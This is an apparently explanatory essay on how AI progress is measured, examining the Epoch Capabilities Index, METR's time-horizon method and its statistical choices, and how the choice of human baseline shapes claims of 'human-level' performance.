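If the true ratio is 2 and the index uses 1.5, the index overstates recent progress relative to earlier progress by a third. As a rough estimate, correcting for this would reduce the speed-up that Ho and colleagues found from 1.96 times to about 1.5 times, removing about half of the increase. The correction may be too large, because estimates made without a penalty are noisier. Epoch AI's current method also pulls the discriminations towards a common value, but it uses the data to set the strength of that pull.

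Shared results are also least informative when they link an old test to a new one, which is where the index depends on them most. Models that took both tests tend to score near the top of the old one and near the bottom of the new one, as P and Q did. The assumed shape of the curve has the most influence at those extremes. Lewis points out that if each test's curve could have a different shape, the data would support only a ranking of the models.

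#### What a single number cannot correct

A change in the mix of skills is harder to deal with. Suppose models steadily gain 5 points a year in knowledge and 15 in reasoning. If the tests at first weight knowledge at 80% and reasoning at 20%, an index based on them rises by 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 points a year. If newer tests reverse the weights, the index rises by 13 points a year. Its growth rate almost doubles even though neither skill is improving any faster.

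The ECI can't separate these two skills because it gives each model only one capability value. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limit and report that several Claude models did better than the index predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a picture was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

The weights also depend partly on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions would be the same.

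#### The case for a real speed-up

Epoch AI's main defense is that the acceleration also appears in two other measures, METR's time horizons and an index built only from mathematics tests. The mathematics index is the more useful check because its subject stays the same, so a general move from knowledge to reasoning can't easily explain its acceleration. Epoch also built it from answers to individual questions, which gives a better basis for estimating how sharp each question is.

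Lewis replies that only one test in the mathematics index dates from before 2024, and that this test's discrimination is 30 to 40% lower than that of the others. The bend in the mathematics index also looks smaller than the bend in the ECI, as expected if the explanation is right, though Lewis admits that this may be wishful thinking.

Lewis takes the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, the fourth measure in Epoch's comparison, as mild support for this explanation, since the mix of tests can't shift when there is only one test. Epoch AI suggests instead that WeirdML shows no acceleration because it allows five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on working under such limits. The result fits both explanations, and a change of pace would be hard to detect with only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

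In one of several checks, Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random 100 times. The median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, so the average pace doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. This check provides little evidence about the speed-up, because random removal mostly preserves the balance between older and newer benchmarks.

In tests from 2024 or later, models looked 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks whose results AI developers publish than on benchmarks whose results they don't. A difference of that size could easily be chance, so developers' tuning for well-known tests doesn't seem to have inflated the index much.

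The case for a speed-up is also weaker because the detection method produces false positives. When Ho and colleagues applied it to simulated data with a constant rate of progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Models probably started to improve faster on mathematics and coding tests in 2024. How much faster they improved in general is much less certain. Epoch AI warns that its evidence is concentrated in those two fields, where training is easier because computers can check answers automatically, and that other kinds of work may not have seen the same speed-up.

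One can also argue for letting the mix of tests change. If reasoning matters more as models become more capable, an index should give it more weight. But a rise in the index then partly reflects a changing definition of capability, and anyone reporting how fast the index is rising should say so.

A better test would follow the same skills across 2024, either with a fixed set of benchmarks or with a method that estimates two capabilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these scores reuse benchmark values from the general index and warns against using them to study long-term trends in different fields.

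### The top scores, and what 5 points mean

Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later that month. Epoch AI's trend, calculated from data up to September, predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction range of roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range.

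Scores at the top of the index are also less certain, because strong models have saturated many of the tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows this with a simplified version of the index. A model that scores 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath gets an estimated ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. One that scores 95% gets 176, give or take 4. In Epoch AI's September data, the 90% range was 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, the leading model.

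Even if the 5-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 were exact, its effect would vary by task. The table shows the results of the index's formula for the two benchmarks compared earlier and for an invented harder one.

| Test | Difficulty | Slope | Expected score at ECI 169 | Expected score at ECI 174 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.5 |
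| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 86.9% | 90.8% | 3.9 |
| Invented hard test | 175 | 0.21 | 22.1% | 44.8% | 22.7 |

The same 5-point gain doubles the score on the hard test but is only a small relative increase on ARC-AGI. The stronger model would complete twice as many tasks for someone whose work resembles the hard test, but someone whose work resembles ARC-AGI would have little reason to pay for it.

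A task outside the index may not follow any of these curves. The index also leaves out speed and price, which Ho and colleagues note can shape people's impressions of a model. A model that scores 5 points higher but is slower and costs ten times as much could be less useful for answering routine emails.

A high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores of any model, but none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

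## Measuring ability by the length of tasks completed

METR's time horizon states a model's ability in hours of human work, a familiar unit, whereas a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning outside the index. The two measures rely on similar statistics. METR reads the hours from a fitted curve, so they depend on the curve's shape, the success rate METR chooses, and the tasks in the suite.

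A time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person, not by how long a model can work alone. METR explains that models typically finish a task several times faster than a person would. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's calculation has four steps.

1. People attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after 1 hour and 4 hours make it a 2-hour task.
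2. The model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

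The curve has the formula

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. In log-odds this becomes β(ln h − ln t), which is the ECI's formula with the logarithm of task length in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 2^β. If β is 1, a model with a 4-hour horizon has even odds on 4-hour tasks, odds of 2 to 1 on 2-hour tasks and odds of 4 to 1 on 1-hour tasks.

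Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, and the slope β determines how far the horizon falls below h. For each model, METR picks the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable.

### Choosing the success rate

The table applies the formula to two invented models.

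| | 50% horizon (h) | Slope (β) | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter curve | 12 hours | 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 20 seconds |
| Steeper curve | 9 hours | 0.95 | 2.1 hours | 4.3 minutes |

A model whose success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer can have a longer time horizon than another model at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%. Changing the required success rate can therefore change the ranking of models, even though an order-preserving change of scale cannot.

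The choice of success threshold can also change the measured rate of progress. If h doubles while β stays the same, the 80% horizon also doubles. If β also rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the 80% horizon grows 3.6 times. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so the choice has made little difference to the doubling time so far. However, both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so their agreement is weaker support than two separate measurements would be.

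A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always passes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it passed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. Users can safely delegate the jobs the model always gets right if they can identify them in advance, but otherwise they have to check everything.

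Some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Writing for METR, a main author on the original time-horizon paper says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If broken tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, every estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### Why more successes can shorten a horizon

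In a March 2026 research note, METR tested the method on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured. The researcher edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The edited model did at least as well as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. The illustrative slopes in the table above produce nearly the same change.

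This happens because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which real models occasionally fail. Each failure adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability. A failure with a predicted chance of 1 in 1,000 adds 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. Minimizing the total penalty can therefore flatten the curve, which lowers its predictions of success for short tasks and raises them for long ones.

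| Task length | Predicted success, flatter curve | Predicted success, steeper curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 28% |

The steeper curve is higher for tasks shorter than about 5½ hours and lower for longer ones. More long tasks would show which curve is right for the longest tasks, but the suite has none above 30 hours. About a quarter of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon came from its failures on easy tasks. The same edit made little difference to the 50% horizons of other models, probably because those horizons were further below the length of the suite's longest tasks.

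One remedy is to give every model the same slope, β. A model's horizon then depends only on its weighted number of passes, so an extra pass can't lower it, and the 50% and 80% horizons always rank models in the same order. METR tested this version and about ten other curves by hiding groups of similar tasks and predicting the results on them, and the common slope did best.

### How much other choices matter

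METR's note also measured the effect of several other choices.

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a penalty on steep slopes (regularization) | Recent models fall by up to 20% | Generally rise |
| Using another reasonable curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% | Rise by up to 100% |
| Using only private tasks | Mostly within 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6 falls by 40% | Most recent models fall |
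| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Leading models fall by perhaps 30% (range 0 to 60%) | Rise by perhaps 20% (range 0 to 50%) |

The penalty on steep slopes was a mistake, and METR corrected it on March 3, 2026. The penalty had lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which exaggerated the growth between them.

The choice of curve affects the ranking of models less than it affects their horizons in hours. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, compares the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time a human takes. The two curves give similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

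About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Without these tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the improvement is real, but the 12-hour figure still depends heavily on a few tasks.

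Noise in the task lengths can also distort time horizons. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the tasks that look longest are probably shorter than they seem. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise, measured how much the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 with the standard curve, the correction was 36% on all tasks and 26% on private ones. A simpler check, capping every task at 8 hours, cut recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%.

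#### The mix of tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It estimates this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its own tasks and recalculating the horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the resulting 95% range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours on this task suite is unreliable.

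The original suite was even thinner. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that it had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of attempts at tasks of 1 to 2 hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all of the tasks of 2 to 4 hours, about six in total, which lowered the whole curve.

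Random sampling from the suite can't show how models would do on other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require visual computer use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google released for their internal research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on Naam's conversion from ECI scores to horizons, but the choice of curve is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

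#### Why the long-run trend is steadier than the horizons

Most of METR's corrections shorten the newest models' horizons more than those of older models, so they matter most for claims about recent progress. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon almost 2.5 times as long, which implies a doubling time of 1.9 months. If only private tasks count and Opus 4.5's horizon stays the same, the doubling time becomes 4.5 months.

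The doubling time of a longer series is much less sensitive to a change in the last horizon. Growth from 2 seconds to 12 hours takes 14.4 doublings. Cutting 40% off the last horizon removes 0.7 of a doubling, which lengthens the average doubling time by about 5%. If the series starts at 2 hours, it contains only 2.6 doublings, and the same cut lengthens the doubling time by 40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) similarly found that uncertainty about human completion times changed METR's doubling time by less than 10% but could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

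### How steady scores become exponential hours

The spacing of METR's tasks largely explains why each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of raw score. The tasks range from about 1 second to about 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If each doubling contained the same number of tasks, it would contain about 6% of the total. A model that passes most tasks shorter than its horizon and fails most longer ones would then gain about 6 points each time its horizon doubled.

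The relationship can be written as

h = h₀ × 2^((s − s₀) / 6)

where s is the score in percent and h₀ is the horizon at a starting score s₀. Suppose a series of models has a one-hour horizon at a score of 60% and gains 12 points a year. Its horizon reaches 4 hours after one year and 16 hours after two. The score rises in a straight line, while the hours grow exponentially.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's exponential trend follows almost automatically from its method. The author recovered the trend from each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, without looking at which tasks the model had passed. In the comments, a METR employee replied that the logistic curve isn't responsible for the exponential growth, because many other curves also produce it. Another commenter noted that the trend depends on when a new model solves the next task.

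The replies are right about the trend. The fit doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian also stress, so nothing in the method forces models to gain the same number of points every year, and they could have stalled at 60%. But the post is right that the horizon adds little to the raw score as a measure of how fast models improve. It converts the score into hours through an exponential function.

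### Hours or their logarithm?

The practical argument for measuring ability in hours is that employers pay for labor by the hour, and a model that can take over a two-day job replaces twice as much work per job as one limited to one-day jobs. If ability means how much work a model can take on, then ability doubles when the horizon doubles, and the growth is exponential. A logarithmic scale makes the step from one minute to two the same size as the step from one week to two, which makes little sense to a manager planning a project.

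One argument for the logarithm is that a modest increase in a task's difficulty can multiply the time a person needs. Differences in skill also tend to multiply times instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. An experienced electrician might find a fault in 20 minutes that takes a trainee 5 hours, but few people would call the electrician 15 times as able. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves steadily in the difficulty it can handle will have an exponentially growing horizon, and that exponential will reflect human working times as much as AI progress.

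Task length in hours is also an indirect measure of economic value. The METR author quoted earlier warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take people more work to fix.

A linear scale in hours is therefore suited to showing how large a job a model can take on, while a logarithmic scale is better for judging the pace of improvement. METR's curve and the errors in human timings are also most regular on the logarithmic scale. But equal steps on that scale are equal gains in ability only if every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

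### Equal multiples that are unequal steps

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula makes a task's difficulty for AI a straight-line function of the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, which can only rise or stay level:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, while β and f are the same for all models. A second version also gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and allowed for similarities between related tasks and between repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, a model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. In the real data, this happened 83% of the time.

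The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A hypothetical example shows how this can affect a trend. Suppose each doubling of task length adds 0.1 units of difficulty in the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes and 1 unit elsewhere, and models gain 1 unit of ability every six months. Their time horizon would double every six months until it reached 2 minutes, climb to 30 minutes in just over two months, then go back to doubling every six months. A chart of time horizons would show a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, even though ability rose at a constant rate.

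The new curves also predict better. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both versions of their method beat a logistic curve with a common slope on all 12 measures of prediction quality. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including GPT-4. Some of the revised horizons for these models fell outside METR's original 95% ranges.

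This doesn't overturn the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian explicitly don't challenge. Their estimates of ability, α, are almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons, once shifted and rescaled. The straight-line assumption was apparently close enough over the whole suite to measure ability well, even where it gave the wrong number of minutes. METR's logarithmic chart may therefore show ability more accurately than it shows time horizons.

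The result also matters for longer tasks, because there is no reason in advance to expect difficulty to keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. A two-week task may be little harder for AI than a two-day task if it takes longer because it involves many similar steps, but it could be much harder if the extra time is spent judging which of several directions is worth pursuing.

### From 7 months to 3.6

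METR's published doubling time has roughly halved since the first estimate.

| Published | Doubling time | Growth per year | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times | About 170, mostly 8 hours or less |
| January 2026 | 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 228, with longer tasks added and some flawed ones removed |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | Much longer and more open-ended tasks added |

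These figures measure different quantities. The 7-month figure describes models released from 2019 onward, while the January 2026 figure describes only recent models. METR also changed its tasks each time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks in the original suite were becoming too short for the leading models, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the new pool of tasks slightly changed the quantity METR was estimating.

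*Yrimon's Shortform* notes that the doubling time shown on METR's graph fell from about 212 days to 128 when METR enlarged the suite. Most of this first drop seems to come from giving recent models their own trend, with the new tasks playing a smaller part, because the old tasks had already shown faster progress among newer models. In August 2025, five months before the change, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days (4.4 months) for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the whole history. The 2025 figure was already close to the one METR published in January, though the comparison is rough because the two cover different periods.

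The original paper had already suggested a doubling time of 3 to 5 months from 2024 onward. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the January update, notes that this estimate rested on only six models. The new data made the acceleration much more credible.

The second drop, from 4.3 months to 3.6, is harder to interpret. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the November update, which covers newer models and a different set of tasks. The correction to the slope penalty also came between the two estimates, but it probably made the drop smaller, because it shortened the horizons of recent models. The forum post about the January data had already put growth since 2024 at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, so the November figure need not mean that progress sped up during 2026.

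To check whether the acceleration is real, researchers could calculate the doubling time on each suite for models from 2025 and early 2026 that both suites can measure. The newest models can't be used for this comparison because their horizons exceed the 16 hours that the old suite can reliably measure. Any difference between the two doubling times would come from the tasks and methods. A faster trend among later models, measured only on the new suite, would then be evidence of a real acceleration.

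The new tasks also show where the trend may not apply. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time of 3.6 months can be accurate for tasks with clear answers, but it is weak evidence of how quickly models are improving at work like this.

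## Choosing the humans to compare with

METR measures time horizons in hours of human work, so they depend on which people it timed. Claims that AI has reached "human level" depend on the same choice. The usual way to make such a claim precise is the human-normalized score:

human-normalized score = (model − chance) / (human − chance)

All three terms are scores on the same test, and "chance" is the score from random answers or random play. A result of 0% means the model does no better than chance, and 100% means it matches the humans' score.

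Suppose guessing earns 25% on a test, and a model starts there and gains 10 points a year. After four years it scores 65%.

| Humans compared with | Their score | Model's human-normalized score after 4 years | Gain per year | Model draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 45% | 200% | 50 points | Year 2 |
| Average expert | 65% | 100% | 25 points | Year 4 |
| Record holder | 95% | 57% | 14 points | Year 7 |

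After four years, the same model is twice as good as humans, equal to them or a little over halfway to their level, depending on which humans it is compared with. This choice can't create or hide an acceleration on this one test, because subtracting and dividing by constants is a linear transformation. The choice matters less when progress is fast. At 40 points a year, the model would pass all three human baselines within 21 months.

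In an average over several tests, the human score also sets each test's weight. If people beat chance by 50 points on a test, each point the model gains adds 2 percentage points to its normalized score. If they beat chance by only 2 points, each point adds 50 percentage points, and that test can dominate the average.

### Atari: a test player or the world record

Researchers who train game-playing agents by trial and error have long reported human-normalized scores on a set of old Atari video games. These scores usually compare the agent with a test player whose results date from 2015. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) instead used the world records they found for 58 games. The median world record was about 4,400% on the usual scale, meaning it beat random play by about 44 times the test player's margin.

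The Rainbow agent had a median score of about 200% against the test player but 4.2% against the world records, and it beat the record in only two games. Its mean scores were much higher, at 800% and 24% respectively, because a few games had very high ratios.

The playing conditions also differed. Record holders had played for hours, while researchers usually stopped their agents after 30 minutes, and sometimes after 5. In an easy game where the agent never dies, it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules with no time limit, and its median normalized score was 2.8%. Their improved version reached 3.1% and beat the record in four games.

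Small differences in procedure matter more on this scale. Adopting the stricter rules, with the 30-minute limit still in place, lowered Rainbow's score by 1.6 points, almost as much as the 1.8-point gain from DQN, a much earlier agent, to Rainbow.

Researchers later claimed superhuman performance when an agent beat the usual human baseline in all 57 games of the standard set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputes this, treating breaking the world records as the mark of superhuman play and arguing that a superhuman agent should also learn more efficiently than people do. The test player is still a reasonable reference for basic competence. A world record is the best result from many attempts, so an agent can fall short of it and still play better than almost everyone.

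### A chart that gives every test its own scale

Another form of human normalization also uses the first result on each test. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew a chart of several benchmarks with the first result at −1 and human performance at 0:

position on the chart = (model − human) / (human − first result)

The chart illustrates their point that models once took decades to pass estimates of human performance and now take a few years. But it can make the lines for newer tests look steeper even when models are improving no faster. In this invented example, people score 90% and models gain 5 points a year on both tests.

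| | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 20% | 75% |
| Gap to humans | 70 points | 15 points |
| Rise on the chart per year | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Years to reach human level | 14 | 3 |

The newer test's line is almost five times as steep only because its first result came from a stronger model. Test designers can offset this by choosing questions that current models fail, which widens the starting gap. The chart doesn't show the size of that gap, so readers can't tell how much of the steepening comes from faster progress. The claim about years still holds, but it describes how long tests last as well as how fast models improve.

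Kiela and colleagues did not treat crossing the zero line as proof of human-like ability. Models scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but no higher than 50% on later rounds of a similar test, for which people wrote questions to fool the models.

### Who took the test, and under what conditions

Recent benchmarks show how much a human score depends on who is recruited. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people and models could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Online crowdworkers scored about 69%, and local students scored 80.8%. A model that scored 75% would be above the crowdworkers but below the students. Crowdworkers who said they were experts in English did no better than the rest, so self-reported expertise is a poor guide to skill.

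The comparison also depends on how researchers summarize the human results. In *SEER* (2025), three people marked the words in each text that expressed an emotion. Many models beat the average person, but only one beat the "best" human, narrowly and on one of two tasks. The benchmark constructs this "best" human by taking whichever of the three did best on each text, so its score can be higher than any one person's. If three people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, at least one of them will be right 94% of the time.

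On some tests, people disagree about the right answer. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. In 14 of 26 comparisons, models scored outside the humans' margin of error, often on datasets where the human annotators disagreed. A "superhuman" score on such a dataset may only mean that a model has learned the quirks of the answer key.

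The time limit can determine whether people or a model scores higher. *PaperBench* (2025) asked people and OpenAI's o1 to replicate AI research papers. The model led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after an hour, and people overtook it after 24 hours of work. Newer models would presumably stay ahead for longer, but comparisons at one hour and at 36 hours could still have different winners.

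Some human baselines now include help from AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark's own AI agent trailed the better of the two attempts on most tasks. Two attempts per task are weak evidence of how people in general would perform. Such a baseline will also rise as AI assistants improve, so a model could make steady progress without getting any closer to it.

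*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to publish the details that would expose such problems, including the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any differences between their test and the AI's. It also asks developers with no human baseline to explain why.

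### A time horizon relative to human testers

METR's 50% horizon uses people to set the length of each task, but it doesn't compare a model's success rate with theirs. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than METR's human testers. Over the same period, this human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, or grew about 80-fold a year, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months, or grew about 3.4-fold a year. Extending the two trends gives a one-month horizon in December 2026 on the human-relative measure and in November 2030 on METR's.

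The calculation fits one logistic curve to the humans' results and another to the model's, then finds where they cross. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, but their success rate falls more slowly than a typical model's. The table shows success rates calculated from the post's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Task length | METR's human testers | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 |
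|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 88% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 42% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 19% | 33% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max starts ahead of the humans and falls behind them somewhere between 4 and 16 hours. The exact point follows from

crossing point in minutes = 2^(lead / loss)

where the lead is the model's advantage in log-odds on one-minute tasks, and the loss is how much of that advantage disappears each time the task length doubles. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a lead of about 1.76 and loses 0.20 per doubling. Its advantage therefore lasts for 8.8 doublings of one minute, or about 440 minutes.

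Claude Opus 4.5 has a smaller lead, about 0.76, but loses only 0.02 per doubling, so its advantage lasts about 38 doublings. With unrounded figures, the post puts the crossing at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was just under 5 hours.

The enormous figure comes from dividing by a number close to zero. If Opus 4.5 lost 0.04 per doubling instead of 0.02, its human-relative horizon would be less than a year. At 444 billion minutes, the curves give both Opus 4.5 and the humans a success rate of roughly 1 in 200,000, so the crossing has no practical meaning. The post includes a warning against reading much into the figure. The data do support the conclusion that Opus 4.5 was more reliable than METR's testers over the range of task lengths METR tested.

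The same division helps explain the faster doubling time. The table shows four hypothetical models with the same lead of 1.6, whose loss per doubling shrinks in equal steps. The human curve comes from METR.

| Model | Loss per doubling | 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 39 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.1 hours | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.3 hours | 4.3 hours |
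| 4 | 0.1 | 6.3 hours | 46 days |

The 50% horizon grows about tenfold, while the human-relative horizon grows about 4,000-fold. A fifth step of the same size would make the human-relative horizon infinite, because the model would then stay ahead of the humans at every task length. So the two doubling times are compatible, and the 1.9-month figure doesn't mean that models were gaining ability three or four times as fast as METR had thought.

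#### Were the testers trying hard enough?

The main objection to the human-relative horizon is that METR's testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. According to the original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the pay scheme encouraged them to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task, but their own 50% horizon was only about 1.5 hours, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low.

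The post replies that human data, though imperfect, are a better guide to human-level ability than a fixed 50% success rate, because nobody has shown that people can reach that rate on very long tasks of this kind. If the measured human curve continued to month-long tasks, people would complete only about 3% of them. This is a fair criticism of defining human level by a long 50% horizon. But METR had no tasks close to a month long, and the human curve is a poor basis for extrapolating that far because people giving up early distorted it.

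To test how much the objection matters, the post supposes that better-motivated people would complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the measured 22%, with no change on one-minute tasks.

| Human success on 16-hour tasks | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (measured) | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes |
| 50% (assumed) | 39.4 minutes | 35.9 minutes |

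Against the better humans, Opus 4.5 loses about 0.15 of its lead per doubling, so the lead is gone after five doublings. The ranking of the two models also reverses.

The forecast in the post is much less sensitive to the change. Using data from before Opus 4.5, it projected that models would beat the measured humans at every task length by September 2026. Raising human success on 16-hour tasks to 50% moved the date to December 2026, and raising it to 80% moved it to April 2027. This stability depends on fitting a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so it would give no date. The hyperbola fitted the human-relative data much better, but the author cautions that the better fit depended heavily on which of the few models were included.

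#### Pay, recruitment and the slope of the trend

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also criticizes the human data behind METR's ordinary horizons. METR recruited its 140 testers for the longer tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that METR had about three usable timings per task. It paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on a task earned the speed bonus, so most testers could earn more by working slowly.

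Slow work and early surrender can both flatter AI, in different ways. If successful testers take longer, the tasks count as longer and models' 50% horizons rise. If testers give up, the human success curve falls and human-relative horizons rise. (Leaving failed attempts out of the timings, as METR does, pushes task lengths the other way.)

A common defense of METR's trend is that errors in the human completion times don't change the doubling time if they are proportionally the same on every task. If every task really took half as long, for example, every horizon would simply halve. Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't uniform. Specialists might finish the long tasks far sooner than METR's testers did but save little time on the short ones, which would make horizons grow more slowly.

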